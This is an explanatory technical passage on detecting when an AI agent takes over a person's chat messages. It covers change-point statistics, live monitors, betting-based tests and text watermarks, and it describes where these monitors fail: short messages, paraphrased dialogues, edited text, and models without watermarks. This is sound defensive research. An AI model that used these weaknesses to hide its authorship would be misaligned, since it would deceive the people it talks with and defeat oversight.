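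Suppose a detector gives Nadia's ten messages the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 0.9. The first six average 0.3 and the last four average 1.05, a difference of 0.75. The square root for a split after message 6 is √(6 × 4 / 10), or about 1.55, so C(6) is about 1.16. No other split exceeds 0.95, so the method correctly places the switch between messages 6 and 7.

However, C(t) has a largest value in every thread, even one that Nadia wrote alone, so the observer needs a threshold below which to report no switch. One way to set it is to shuffle the scores many times and count how often the largest value is at least as high as in the real order. There are 210 ways to place the four highest scores among ten positions, and only two of them, with all four at the start or all four at the end, give a value as high as 1.16. A random order would therefore match the real one about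 1% of the time.

For the same reason, a short thread can provide only limited evidence. If the agent had written only message 10, a random order would still put that message first or last one time in five, however extreme its score. An observer could overcome this limit only with outside knowledge of how much Nadia's scores normally vary.

### Weighting messages by length

Plain CUSUM weights every message equally, which is a serious weakness in chat. Suppose messages 1 to 9 keep their scores and have 40 tokens each, but the agent's last message is a two-token reply, such as "See you", that happens to score −1.5. The average score after message 6 falls from 1.05 to 0.45, and C(6) drops to 0.23. A split after message 9 now gives 1.96, so the method places the switch just before the short reply and misses the actual handoff.

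The remedy is to give each message a weight and replace the message counts with sums of weights:

W(t) = √[A × B / (A + B)] × |weighted average before the split − weighted average after it|

A and B are the total weights before and after the split. Since the variance of a score falls roughly in proportion to message length, the number of tokens is a natural weight. If a 40-token message has a weight of 1, the two-token reply has a weight of 0.05. W(6) is then 1.08 and W(9) is 0.46, which restores the correct answer.

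| Split after message | Original scores, plain CUSUM | Short message 10, plain CUSUM | Short message 10, weighted CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| 6 | **1.16** | 0.23 | **1.08** |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.32 | **1.96** | 0.46 |

### Finding several switches

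If Nadia returns after her meeting, the thread has two switches, and a single split can't describe both. Suppose the agent wrote only messages 4 to 7, with the same averages as before (0.3 for Nadia and 1.05 for the agent). A split after message 3 then compares Nadia's first three messages with a mixture of the agent's messages and her own later ones. C(3) is only 0.62 over the whole thread, but 0.98 over messages 1 to 7, because those contain only one switch.

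The narrowest-over-threshold search draws many random stretches of the thread and finds the largest CUSUM value in each. Among the stretches whose value passes a threshold, it picks the shortest, because that one is the least likely to contain a second switch. It places a switch at the point where that stretch's CUSUM value is largest. The search then divides the thread there and repeats the procedure on both sides until no stretch passes the threshold.

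Li and colleagues adapted the search to text written by people and language models. They used the weighted CUSUM and measured the length of a stretch by its total weight. Their experiments used 200 random stretches and a threshold of √(log N). A change point marks a change in score but doesn't identify the writer, so they then score each run as a whole, sort the runs into two groups by score, and label the higher group AI. If the search finds no switch, they classify the whole text at once.

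### How exact the estimate can be

Li and colleagues also prove how far the estimated switch can be from the true one. Write σᵢ² for the variance of message i's score, and μ_AI and μ_human for the average scores of AI and human messages. If the weights are 1/σᵢ², then with probability at least 1 − δ the search finds the right number of switches, and for each of them

Σ 1/σᵢ² ≤ K × log(N/δ) / (μ_AI − μ_human)²

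The sum runs over the messages between the true switch and the estimated one, and K is a constant left unspecified in the proof. Long messages have smaller variances and add more to the sum than short ones, so the estimate can misplace fewer of them. If variance is inversely proportional to length, the sum is proportional to the number of misplaced tokens. The corresponding bound for plain CUSUM depends on the largest variance in the text, so a single two-token reply weakens the guarantee for the whole thread.

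For Nadia's thread, which has 157 words in total, the right-hand side comes to about 85 tokens. This assumes ten messages, δ = 0.05, K = 1 and the gap per token from Janga and Zhan's simulation (a quarter of a standard deviation). Doubling the gap would cut the figure to about 21 tokens, roughly the length of one of her agent's messages. Both figures are rough because the true K may be larger or smaller.

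The guarantee holds only if every run contains enough text for the size of the gap. The basic proof also assumes that the scores are independent and their variances are known. Li and colleagues relax both assumptions. The variances need only be right to within a constant factor, and neighbouring scores may depend on each other as long as the dependence fades with distance, though this makes the bound looser. The proof still assumes one average for all human text and one for all AI text. If Nadia's average shifts when she moves from haggling to making arrangements, the search will report the shift as a switch.

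Their last main result is that, for a text with one switch, no method using the same scores can guarantee a worst-case error smaller than the weighted method's by more than a constant factor. Statisticians call a method with this property minimax optimal. The result applies to a fixed score, so an observer who wants a much better guarantee has to improve the score or use other evidence, such as message times.

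### Testing the weighted method

To compare methods, researchers need a measure that gives partial credit for a near miss. WindowDiff does this by sliding a window along the text, counting the true and estimated switches inside it at each position, and averaging the difference between the two counts. A perfect score is zero, and in the version that Li and colleagues use, the score can exceed 1 when a method reports many false switches.

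In Nadia's thread, a window covering three neighbouring gaps between messages has seven possible positions. An estimate that places the switch one message late differs from the true segmentation in two of them, for a WindowDiff of 0.29. Reporting no switch gives 0.43, and placing it three messages late gives 0.57. A method that finds no switch can therefore get a better (lower) score than one that puts the switch in the wrong place.

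Li and colleagues took 100 human documents from each of three collections and had models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 write part of each one, with a single switch between human and AI text at a random point. They scored the sentences with AdaDetectGPT, a trained variant of Fast-DetectGPT. The table shows WindowDiff scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Wikipedia passages | News | Stories |
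|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted CUSUM search | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Plain CUSUM search | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Majority vote among neighbouring sentences | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Each sentence separately | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| TextTiling | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

TextTiling, an older program that looks for changes of topic, found no switch in any of these documents, so its row shows the score a method gets by always answering "none". The weighted search scored much better than that on news but barely better on stories, where it reported an average of 2.6 switches too many. In a further test on stories by GPT-5-mini, the best WindowDiff came from a threshold so high that the search almost never reported a switch. A low WindowDiff alone is therefore weak evidence that a method can find switches.

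Classifying each sentence separately did badly on longer texts because every misclassified sentence creates false switches. On stories, it produced about 12 extra switches. Pooling evidence from neighbouring sentences removed most of them.

The table shows almost no benefit from the weights. The weights helped when Li and colleagues treated whole paragraphs as the units and let their lengths vary. The weighted search's lead over the plain one grew as the lengths varied more, up to a range of one to eight sentences. Chat resembles that test more than it resembles an article, because message lengths vary so much. The best weight in their experiments was the square of the length, although in the simple theory it is the length itself.

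On the CoAuthor essays, both CUSUM searches scored 0.36. SegFormer, which had trained on part of the same collection, scored 0.39, and the method that treated each sentence separately scored 0.70. Here the weighted search had the opposite fault, missing an average of 2.7 switches per essay.

### Combining the fit of each run with the contrast at each cut

*LA-CPD* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) decides how many switches to report by comparing complete divisions of the text and choosing the best one, rather than by applying a threshold. It first fine-tunes a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, to score AI sentences higher than human ones. It then evaluates each division in two ways.

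The first is how well a single score level describes each run. For a run whose weighted average score is m, the misfit is

V = Σ wᵢ × (scoreᵢ − m)²

where the weight wᵢ is proportional to the square of the sentence's length. Misfit alone isn't enough, because more cuts always allow a closer fit. LA-CPD therefore also measures the contrast between the neighbourhoods on either side of a cut, up to six sentences each way:

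E = [A × B / (A + B)] × (average on the left − average on the right)²

A and B are the total weights of the two neighbourhoods. E is the square of the weighted CUSUM, restricted to a window around the cut. One odd sentence affects E less than it affects a comparison of two adjacent scores. The loss for a division is 1.25 times the total misfit of its runs, minus 0.75 times the total contrast at its cuts.

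To find the best division without trying them all, LA-CPD uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. Suppose the best division of the first e sentences with k cuts has its last cut after sentence t. The cuts before it must then form the best division of the first t sentences with k − 1 cuts, since otherwise a better one could replace it. LA-CPD therefore finds the best divisions with no cuts, uses them to find the best with one cut, and continues up to three.

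It then has to choose between no cuts, one, two or three. For each number k it takes the total misfit R of the best division and computes

N × log(R/N) + 10 × (k + 1)

The smallest value is best. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds 10 for each extra cut, a penalty modelled on the Akaike information criterion. With Nadia's original scores and equal weights, R is 1.56 with no cuts and 0.21 with one cut after message 6. The values are −8.6 and −18.6, so one cut is clearly better than none. A second cut could lower R only to 0.18, which would raise the value to −10.2, so one cut is still best.

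Yang and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 documents made from news articles and stories. Humans wrote a fifth of these entirely, and GPT-5.5 wrote parts of the others. In the table, accuracy is the share of sentences with the right label. F1 measures how well a method finds whole AI passages, counting a passage as found if the predicted and true passages overlap by more than half of their combined extent. The baseline also weights sentences by length and penalises extra cuts, but it leaves out the contrast term. Yang and colleagues name it after Li and colleagues' weighted method, but it doesn't use the narrowest-over-threshold search.

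| Documents | Weighted baseline: accuracy / F1 | LA-CPD: accuracy / F1 | LA-CPD told the number of switches: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.747 / 0.552 | 0.796 / 0.600 | 0.866 / 0.736 |
| Human only | 0.786 / – | 0.907 / – | 1.000 / – |
| One switch, between sentences | 0.793 / 0.749 | 0.791 / 0.768 | 0.910 / 0.945 |
| One switch, within a sentence | 0.787 / 0.746 | 0.817 / 0.813 | 0.908 / 0.935 |
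| Two switches | 0.633 / 0.280 | 0.714 / 0.338 | 0.714 / 0.456 |
| Three switches | 0.737 / 0.550 | 0.750 / 0.562 | 0.797 / 0.679 |

LA-CPD's overall WindowDiff was 0.231, compared with 0.270 for the baseline. It fell to 0.186 when LA-CPD was given the number of switches. Much of LA-CPD's lead over the baseline came from human-only documents, where it raised fewer false alarms. The two methods performed equally well on documents with one switch between sentences.

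The weak result on two switches matters for conversations because control switches twice when an AI agent covers for someone who later returns. LA-CPD found few of the AI passages between the switches, even when given the number of switches. One likely reason is that these passages could be as short as 40 tokens, while LA-CPD's default settings require every passage to contain at least six sentences.

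Knowing the number of switches helped much more on some unfamiliar data. On Wikipedia-based texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had continued, LA-CPD's accuracy was 0.552 and its F1 was 0.040. When Yang and colleagues supplied the true number of switches and kept the same sentence scores, accuracy rose to 0.894 and F1 to 0.918. The scores were good enough to locate the switch, but the penalty had made LA-CPD produce the wrong number of cuts. An investigator who knows that Nadia turned her agent on once, and only needs to find out when, has a much easier problem than one who only suspects that she did.

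### From documents to threads

The account's owner or agent sends each message as a unit, so a handoff falls between two messages and the search doesn't have to go word by word. Nadia's ten messages have nine gaps, which give only 130 possible divisions with up to three switches. A computer can check them all, and it can examine all 45 stretches of two or more messages instead of drawing stretches at random.

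The small number of messages causes more trouble. LA-CPD's default settings require at least six messages in each run, so they can't locate a handoff in a thread of fewer than 12, and Nadia's has ten. LA-CPD would treat her messages as one run and label them all human whatever their scores, because that is its rule for texts without a cut. The minimum run is six because the contrast window is six sentences wide, so an observer could shorten both. But accuracy on Yang and colleagues' documents fell from 0.796 to 0.766 with a window of three and to 0.702 with a window of one, which is below the weighted baseline.

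The messages are also short, so joining them may help. Li and colleagues describe a version of their search that scores all the text on each side of a split as one passage, instead of averaging separate scores. This is slow for long documents because the detector has to run again for every candidate split, but a thread has few candidates. For a split after message 6, the detector would score one passage of 63 words and another of 94. People also spread one thought over several messages, as Nadia does when she corrects the bicycle's age a minute after stating it, and it makes sense to join such messages before scoring them.

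Unlike the documents in these experiments, this conversation has Tom's replies between Nadia's messages. If an observer ran the search on the whole conversation in order, every change of speaker could look like a change of author. The observer should instead make a separate series for each account. A detector that estimates token probabilities should still read Tom's preceding message as context, because "Yes, 6 is fine" is a predictable answer to "Can I come at 6?" but a surprising way to open a conversation. It should leave his tokens out of Nadia's score.

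Even then, the new topic after message 6 could raise Nadia's scores without a handoff. Comparing her scores with Tom's is a rough check. If his rise at the same point, the new topic is a likely cause, unless he has switched on an agent too. If only hers rise, a handoff becomes more plausible, although a change of topic can affect the scores of questions and answers differently.

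## Detecting the switch while the conversation is still running

Tom would want to know about a handoff before he sets out to collect the bicycle. A live monitor has to decide after every message whether to raise an alarm, using only the messages so far. It should have a short detection delay, which is the number of messages the new writer sends up to and including the one that sets off the alarm.

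A monitor that decides after every message has many chances to make an error. Suppose a detector is right about 99% of human messages and the monitor raises an alarm at the first message flagged as AI. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% over ten human messages, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the general formula, 1 − δᵀ for accuracy δ and T texts. As T grows, this approaches 1 for any detector that makes mistakes on human text. Rerunning the search designed for finished threads after each message has the same flaw, because every rerun is another chance to cross the threshold. A live monitor therefore needs a rule whose error rate covers the whole series of decisions.

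### Page's running sum

The statistician E. S. Page published such a rule in 1954. Like the method for finished threads, it goes by the name CUSUM, but it keeps a running sum instead of comparing averages on both sides of every split:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + score of message t − k)

The sum starts at zero. The reference value k lies between the average human score and the average AI score, so human messages tend to push the sum down and AI messages tend to push it up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of human messages doesn't delay the alarm once an agent takes over. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a chosen level h.

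In the running example, Nadia's messages average 0.3 and her agent's average 1.05, so k is the midpoint, 0.675. With h = 0.8, the alarm goes off at message 9.

| Message | Score | Score minus 0.675 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Always negative | 0 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.650 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.625 | **1.275** |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 1.500 |

The delay is three messages. The sum was last at zero after message 6, which correctly places the switch between messages 6 and 7. But message 9 gives out Nadia's address, so a monitor meant to protect her would have been one message too late.

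The midpoint is the standard choice. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that a reference value half the expected shift above the old average gives the shortest average delay for a shift of that size, among all charts with the same false alarm rate. This holds only if you know how the scores behave before and after the switch, and Tom doesn't know how Nadia's agent writes. If the agent's scores averaged 0.7, the sum would rise by an average of only 0.025 per message and take about 32 messages to reach 0.8. A lower k would catch that agent sooner but react more slowly to one with high scores.

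Short messages need less weight here too, as in Li and colleagues' method for finished texts. Suppose message 8 were a two-token "See you" with a score of −1.5. It would reset the running sum to zero and delay the alarm until message 10. Multiplying its contribution by 0.05, the weight from the earlier example, would leave the sum at 0.32, and the alarm would come at message 9 as before.

### Choosing the alarm level

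A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms and longer delays. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of messages before a false alarm when no switch happens. The table gives approximate values for k = 0.675, assuming that scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Nadia's six scores vary less than that, but real messages are likely to vary more than these invented ones.

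| Alarm level | Alarm in Nadia's thread | Average run length | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Message 7 | 14 messages | 2 messages |
| 0.8 | Message 9 | 50 messages | 3 messages |
| 1.6 | None by message 10 | 600 messages | 5 messages |
| 2.4 | None by message 10 | 7,000 messages | 7 messages |

Once the alarm level is fairly high, raising it by another 0.8 adds about two messages of delay and makes false alarms more than ten times rarer. This pattern is general. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) reviews results showing that the best achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, divided by a measure of how different the two kinds of data are. A platform that monitors long-lived accounts can therefore use a strict alarm level, but in a ten-message sale, even five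 messages of delay may be too many.

An observer can set the level from data. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) searches for the level that gives the chart the desired average run length. For an account, the data would be old threads that its owner certainly wrote.

However, the average run length doesn't show how often a monitor raises an alarm very early. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first message half the time and at message 1,999 the other half has an average run length of 1,000. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) points out a related problem in hospitals, where many simultaneous false alarms could overwhelm the staff even if the average rate is low.

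### Testing by betting

Page's rule needs a model of the scores to predict its false alarms. Chen and Wang avoid this by treating detection as a series of bets against the claim that a source is human. In each round, their algorithm scores the new text from the source and a random text from a pool of human writing. If g is the human text's score minus the new text's score, the bettor's wealth changes as follows:

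Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 − θₜ × gₜ)

Wealth starts at 1. The algorithm chooses the bet θ before it receives the new scores, and a positive bet wins when the source scores higher than the human text. The algorithm adjusts θ based on past results and keeps it between −1/(2d) and 1/(2d), where d is an upper limit on the size of g, so that wealth never becomes negative.

If the source and the human pool have the same average score, the bets are fair and no strategy can make expected wealth grow. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the chance of ever becoming rich by luck:

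P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the algorithm declares the source an AI when wealth reaches 20, and the chance of a false declaration is at most 5% no matter how long the algorithm runs.

Suppose the human comparison texts always scored 0.3 and the bet stayed at 0.5. Message 7, which scored 1.1, would multiply wealth by 1.4. The agent's four messages together would multiply it by about 3.5, and at that rate wealth would take ten agent messages to grow from 1 to 20.

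The guarantee protects Nadia only if her average score matches the pool's. Any lasting difference, in either direction, would eventually cause the test to classify her as an AI. Chen and Wang therefore allow a tolerance ε for differences between human writers. They run two bettors, one for each direction, each with a threshold of 2/α. A wide tolerance protects more people but makes an AI with nearly human scores slower or impossible to detect.

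They also bound the expected time to detect an AI source. Without the tolerance, and up to a constant factor, it is at most

(d² / Δ²) × ln(d / (αΔ)) + d⁴ / Δ⁴

where Δ is the gap between the average scores. A stricter α adds little, since it appears only inside the logarithm. A small gap is expensive, because halving Δ multiplies the second term by 16. This bound assumes that the texts are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

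In the main experiments, the source published either real news about the 2024 Olympics or imitations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2. The comparison pool contained 500 human news articles. Chen and Wang tested 10 scores and 20 values of α between 0.005 and 0.1, running each setting 1,000 times with at most 500 texts per run. When they supplied the correct d and ε, the false positive rate stayed below α for every score, and the best scores, including Fast-DetectGPT, identified an AI source after about 100 texts. When the algorithm estimated both values from the first ten texts, detection took about 300 texts with most scores. Some combinations also had a false positive rate above α, because the estimate of d was too small and wealth could become negative.

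The test was faster on older material from GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. With Fast-DetectGPT, it needed about 40 texts when the human pool covered the same kind of writing and about 80 when it didn't. Even 40 news articles contain far more evidence than Nadia's thread, so this test suits accounts that publish for months better than a single sale.

The test also answers a different question from Tom's. He wants to know whether control changed partway through, but the test takes everything the source has written since the start and compares it with human writing. Nearly all the scores worked well when Chen and Wang tried a source with 200 human texts and 300 by PaLM 2, but rejecting the claim that every text is human doesn't show where the AI texts begin.

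A late switch also takes time to detect. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Optimistic Interior Point Methods for Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, simulated a source whose average shifted at step 300. The test's wealth began to rise sharply only about 100 steps later. With the original betting strategy, it did not reach the thresholds for small α within the 500-step limit. With either of two new strategies, which can place bets up to twice as large, it reached all of them.

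### Starting a new bet at every message

The remedy is to start a new bet at every message, so that one of them begins exactly at the switch. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a general theory of such schemes. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence for a change whose expected value, when nothing has changed, never exceeds the number of messages so far. One way to build it is to give each new bet a stake of 1 and add up the wealth of all the bets:

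Mₜ = Lₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1)

Message t multiplies the value of every open bet by Lₜ. Tracking only the most valuable bet, instead of the sum of all bets, gives Mₜ = Lₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1), which is the multiplicative form of Page's rule. Raising an alarm when M reaches b guarantees an average run length, the mean number of messages before a false alarm, of at least b.

For Nadia's thread, let L = 1 + 0.5 × (score − 0.3). M grows to 6.1 by message 6, mostly because of the new stakes, and then to 31 by message 10. An alarm level of 20 would stop the monitor at message 9 but guarantee an average run length of only 20 messages. At a level of 1,000, the agent would have to send about 15 messages before the alarm.

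That is slow, but the delay doesn't depend on how long Nadia wrote before the switch. The proof in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) relies on the total being at least as large as the bet that started with the agent's first message, so the alarm can't come later than it would from that bet alone. The average delay is therefore no longer than a fresh test would take on AI text, provided the messages after the switch are independent of those before it. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) proves that, whenever a sequential test can reliably recognise the new data, some change detector has a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. In the example, raising the level from 1,000 to 10,000 would add about seven messages.

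E-detectors also rule out the lopsided monitor described earlier. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first t messages is at most t/b. With b = 1,000, that chance is at most 1% over ten messages. A false alarm may still be certain if the conversation runs long enough. To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, Shin and colleagues give the bets smaller stakes that add up to no more than 1. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the switch.

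A platform has to consider all its accounts together. If people send a million messages a day and each account's monitor runs for an average of 1,000 messages before a false alarm, the platform could face about 1,000 false alarms a day. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) gives procedures that control the expected share of alarms that are false. In one of them, the evidence against each flagged account must reach K/(αr), where K is the number of accounts and r is the number flagged. With 1,000 accounts and α = 0.05, a single flagged account needs evidence of 20,000, while ten flagged together need 2,000 each. The bet on any one switch time needs even more evidence, because the monitor divides its stake among the possible times.

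### When messages depend on one another

Nadia's messages aren't independent, because a polite mood or a practical topic can raise several scores in a row. With k = 0.675, three consecutive scores of 0.95 push Page's sum past 0.8. Under the assumptions of the table above, three scores at least that high would occur together about once in 1,100 tries. If one mood sets all three, the chance could be close to one in ten, which is roughly the chance of a single score that high.

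Polunchenko and Raghavan cite several case studies in which charts designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on correlated data. A common fix is to predict each score from the previous one and monitor only the prediction error. This removes ordinary carry-over between messages, but it can weaken the signal. If half of each deviation carries over to the next message, a lasting rise of 0.75 in the scores raises the first prediction error by 0.75 but each later one by only 0.375.

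Betting methods need a weaker condition than independence. The e-detector above stays valid as long as Nadia's expected score, given her earlier messages, never exceeds 0.3 (and no score is low enough to make L negative). A run of practical messages could break that condition, since one high score would make another more likely. Raising the tolerated average to 0.5 would cover moderate changes of topic, but the detector would take longer to notice a switch. Watermarks avoid much of this problem because, according to *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026), the test can draw independent evidence from each token.

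Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, offer a way to handle any pattern of dependence within a text. Applied to chat, it would work like this:

1. Collect 99 complete threads that people wrote, and run the monitor on each one to the end.
2. Record the highest value that the running sum reaches in each thread.
3. In a new thread, raise an alarm only if the running sum exceeds all 99 recorded values.

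The chance of a false alarm at any point in a human thread is then at most 1%. Checking early adds no risk because the highest value so far can't exceed the highest value of the complete thread. A method that divides the 1% equally among 12 separate checks would need at least 1,199 threads.

The new thread must be comparable to the old ones in topic, length and writer, so a monitor calibrated on office chat shouldn't be used on bicycle sales. The 1% limit on false alarms applies to each thread separately, so a platform with a million human threads could still have 10,000 false alarms. Mandap and colleagues didn't test how many AI texts their method catches. One unusual human thread among the 99 could raise the alarm threshold so high that the monitor misses most agents.

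### How much conversation a classifier needs

Li, Han and Yuan (2024), in *SPADE*, measured how quickly trained classifiers recognise an AI customer in hotel-booking chats. They used GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B to produce AI versions of 616 human dialogues in three ways: two models talked to each other, one model wrote a whole dialogue from a description of the customer's goal, or a model paraphrased a human dialogue. They trained the classifiers on complete dialogues, then tested them on only the customer's first one, two, three or four messages.

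The table gives macro-F1 for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned as a classifier in the SPADE experiments. The "partial" rows show results when the training data also included shortened dialogues.

| AI dialogues and training | 1 message | 2 messages | 3 messages | 4 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models talking, complete | 0.710 | 0.955 | 0.983 | 0.995 |
| Two models talking, partial | 0.979 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
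| Written from a goal, complete | 0.756 | 0.901 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Written from a goal, partial | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.953 |
| Paraphrased, complete | 0.629 | 0.717 | 0.797 | 0.836 |
| Paraphrased, partial | 0.696 | 0.861 | 0.892 | 0.893 |

Accuracy rises with every message, and the first message is by far the hardest to classify. RoBERTa often misclassified openings in which an AI customer greeted the hotel service and asked for help finding a named guest house. A human customer in the same collection opened with almost the same words. Paraphrased dialogues remained the hardest to detect, probably because they keep the structure of a human conversation.

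Training on shortened dialogues raised the first score in the table from 0.710 to 0.979, so part of the difficulty with openings came from the training data. But the same step lowered a simpler neural network's two-message score from 0.878 to 0.670 on dialogues written from a goal.

The high scores also depended on the test dialogues being similar to the training data. On two other collections of customer-service dialogues, with Gemini 1.5 as the AI customer, RoBERTa's macro-F1 ranged from 0.333 to 0.797, depending on the training data. A classifier that gives the same answer every time scores 0.333 on balanced data.

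Extra history helped in these tests because the same kind of customer wrote all of it. After a handoff, the previous writer's messages could hide the change, and Zhou and Rui's detector has the same risk. A live monitor could instead score a short window of recent messages and feed each score into a running sum. Its alarm level would have to be calibrated for that window, because overlapping windows share messages and their scores are far from independent.

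### Detecting the return to the human

When Nadia takes over again after her meeting, the monitor has to look for a fall in the scores. Leaving the original sum running would detect the switch slowly. If the agent had sent 40 messages, the sum would be around 15. Each of Nadia's messages would lower it by 0.375, so she would have to write about 38 messages to bring it below the alarm level.

After the first alarm, the monitor should therefore start a second sum that adds k minus each score. If Nadia wrote messages 11 and 12 and they scored 0.3 and 0.2, this sum would reach 0.375 and then 0.85, which passes the alarm level of 0.8.

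The arithmetic is the same in the other direction, but its assumptions are harder to justify. The false alarm rate now depends on how the agent's scores vary, which depends on the model, its instructions and any editing by Nadia. A pool of human messages can't show this. The agent's messages since the handoff could, but Nadia's agent sends only four, and the first alarm comes at the third.

Swapping the direction also causes a problem for some betting methods. Shin and colleagues note that a test can bet against the claim that two streams of data have the same distribution, but they know of no powerful test for the reverse case, in which the streams differ at first and then become the same. Before the human returns, "different from human writing" is too vague to bet against, because it includes agents whose writing is almost human. The monitor must either bet against a more specific claim,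 such as that the agent's expected score is at least 0.9, or look for any change from the account's recent behaviour.

Either approach may miss a brief return. If Nadia wrote only message 11 and the agent then sent a message that scored 1.1, the second sum would rise to 0.375 and fall straight back to zero.

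## Watermarks in text that people have partly edited

The scores in the previous sections depend on habits of wording, which can shift when Nadia changes the subject. A watermark is a pattern that the model's provider deliberately adds to the text, and the provider can calculate how often unwatermarked text would pass the test by chance. That rate is the same whether Nadia is haggling or giving directions, and whether or not English is her first language.

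A text watermark is a pattern of many small word choices. Adding human-written text around an AI message dilutes the pattern, and editing the message destroys part of it.

### Green lists and the z-score

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a scheme that divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model picks each token. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking but repeatable number, combines a secret key with one or more preceding tokens. This number determines the lists, so they change from token to token. The software then makes the green tokens a little more likely. *XMark* (2026) explains that green tokens therefore appear more often in the finished text, and that this surplus is the signal detectors look for.

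To favour the green tokens, the software adds a bonus to their scores just before it converts the scores into probabilities. In the earlier example, "tomorrow" had a probability of 0.5 and "today" and "tonight" 0.25 each. If only "tonight" is green, a bonus of 2 multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.71. If a red word had started with a probability of 0.99, the same bonus to the green tokens would lower it to no less than 0.93.

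A verifier who has the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without the model or the prompt, and count the green tokens. If a share γ of tokens is green in ordinary text, the test statistic for a text with T tokens, G of them green, is

z = (G − γT) / √[T × γ × (1 − γ)]

This is the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations. A threshold of 2.33 flags about 1% of texts without the watermark.

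If 25% of tokens are green in ordinary text and 60% are green in watermarked text, an AI message of 60 tokens has about 36 green tokens, compared with the 15 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 3.35, so z is about 6.3. About one in 100 million human messages of that length would have 36 or more green tokens.

### Gumbel-max sampling

The bonus changes the model's probabilities, which can make its writing worse, as Li, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, point out. The Gumbel-max scheme, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed, avoids this. The key and the preceding tokens generate a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

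log(U) / P

where P is the token's probability. Suppose U is 0.3 for "tomorrow", 0.8 for "today" and 0.1 for "tonight". The three values are −2.4, −0.9 and −9.2, so the software picks "today". With another key it might have picked "tomorrow". Averaged over all keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires.

The verifier recomputes U for each token in the text. In human writing U averages 0.5, because the writer chose the words without the key. In watermarked text it tends to be higher, because a high U makes a token more likely to be chosen. A chosen token with probability P has an average U of 1/(1 + P), which is 0.8 when P is 0.25 but only 0.53 when P is 0.9.

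Most of the evidence therefore comes from places where the model could have chosen among several words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* in which "Mathematica" is the only correct next word, so the watermark can't affect the choice. Much of the text in a bicycle sale is similarly constrained. When Nadia's agent gives her address in message 9, the street name and house number carry almost no watermark signal.

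Repetition can also distort the test's result. If Nadia uses the same phrase five times, its tokens receive nearly the same numbers each time, so the verifier should count the phrase only once.

### Which models carry a text watermark

Three large providers have adopted text watermarks. Google marks text from its Gemini models with a system called SynthID and has released the text version as open-source software, according to InfoQ (2026).

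Anthropic uses a version of the same method for Claude, in which the key and a few preceding words determine each word choice. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models whose text carries the mark, from Claude Fable 5.2 back to older ones such as Haiku 4.5. The policy applies worldwide. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is.

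OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes it as a phased response to European law. According to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU would get the mark over the following weeks, and developers anywhere could switch it on for some models, but OpenAI did not make it a global default. More marked text may follow, since providers had until 2 December to bring older models into line with EU rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

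Tom can't easily check for a watermark himself. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. Each provider also has its own key, so an investigator who doesn't know which model Nadia's agent uses has to try each detector in turn. If the agent runs on an open model on her own computer, its text may have no watermark, because whoever runs the model decides how it picks tokens.

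### Dilution in a long thread

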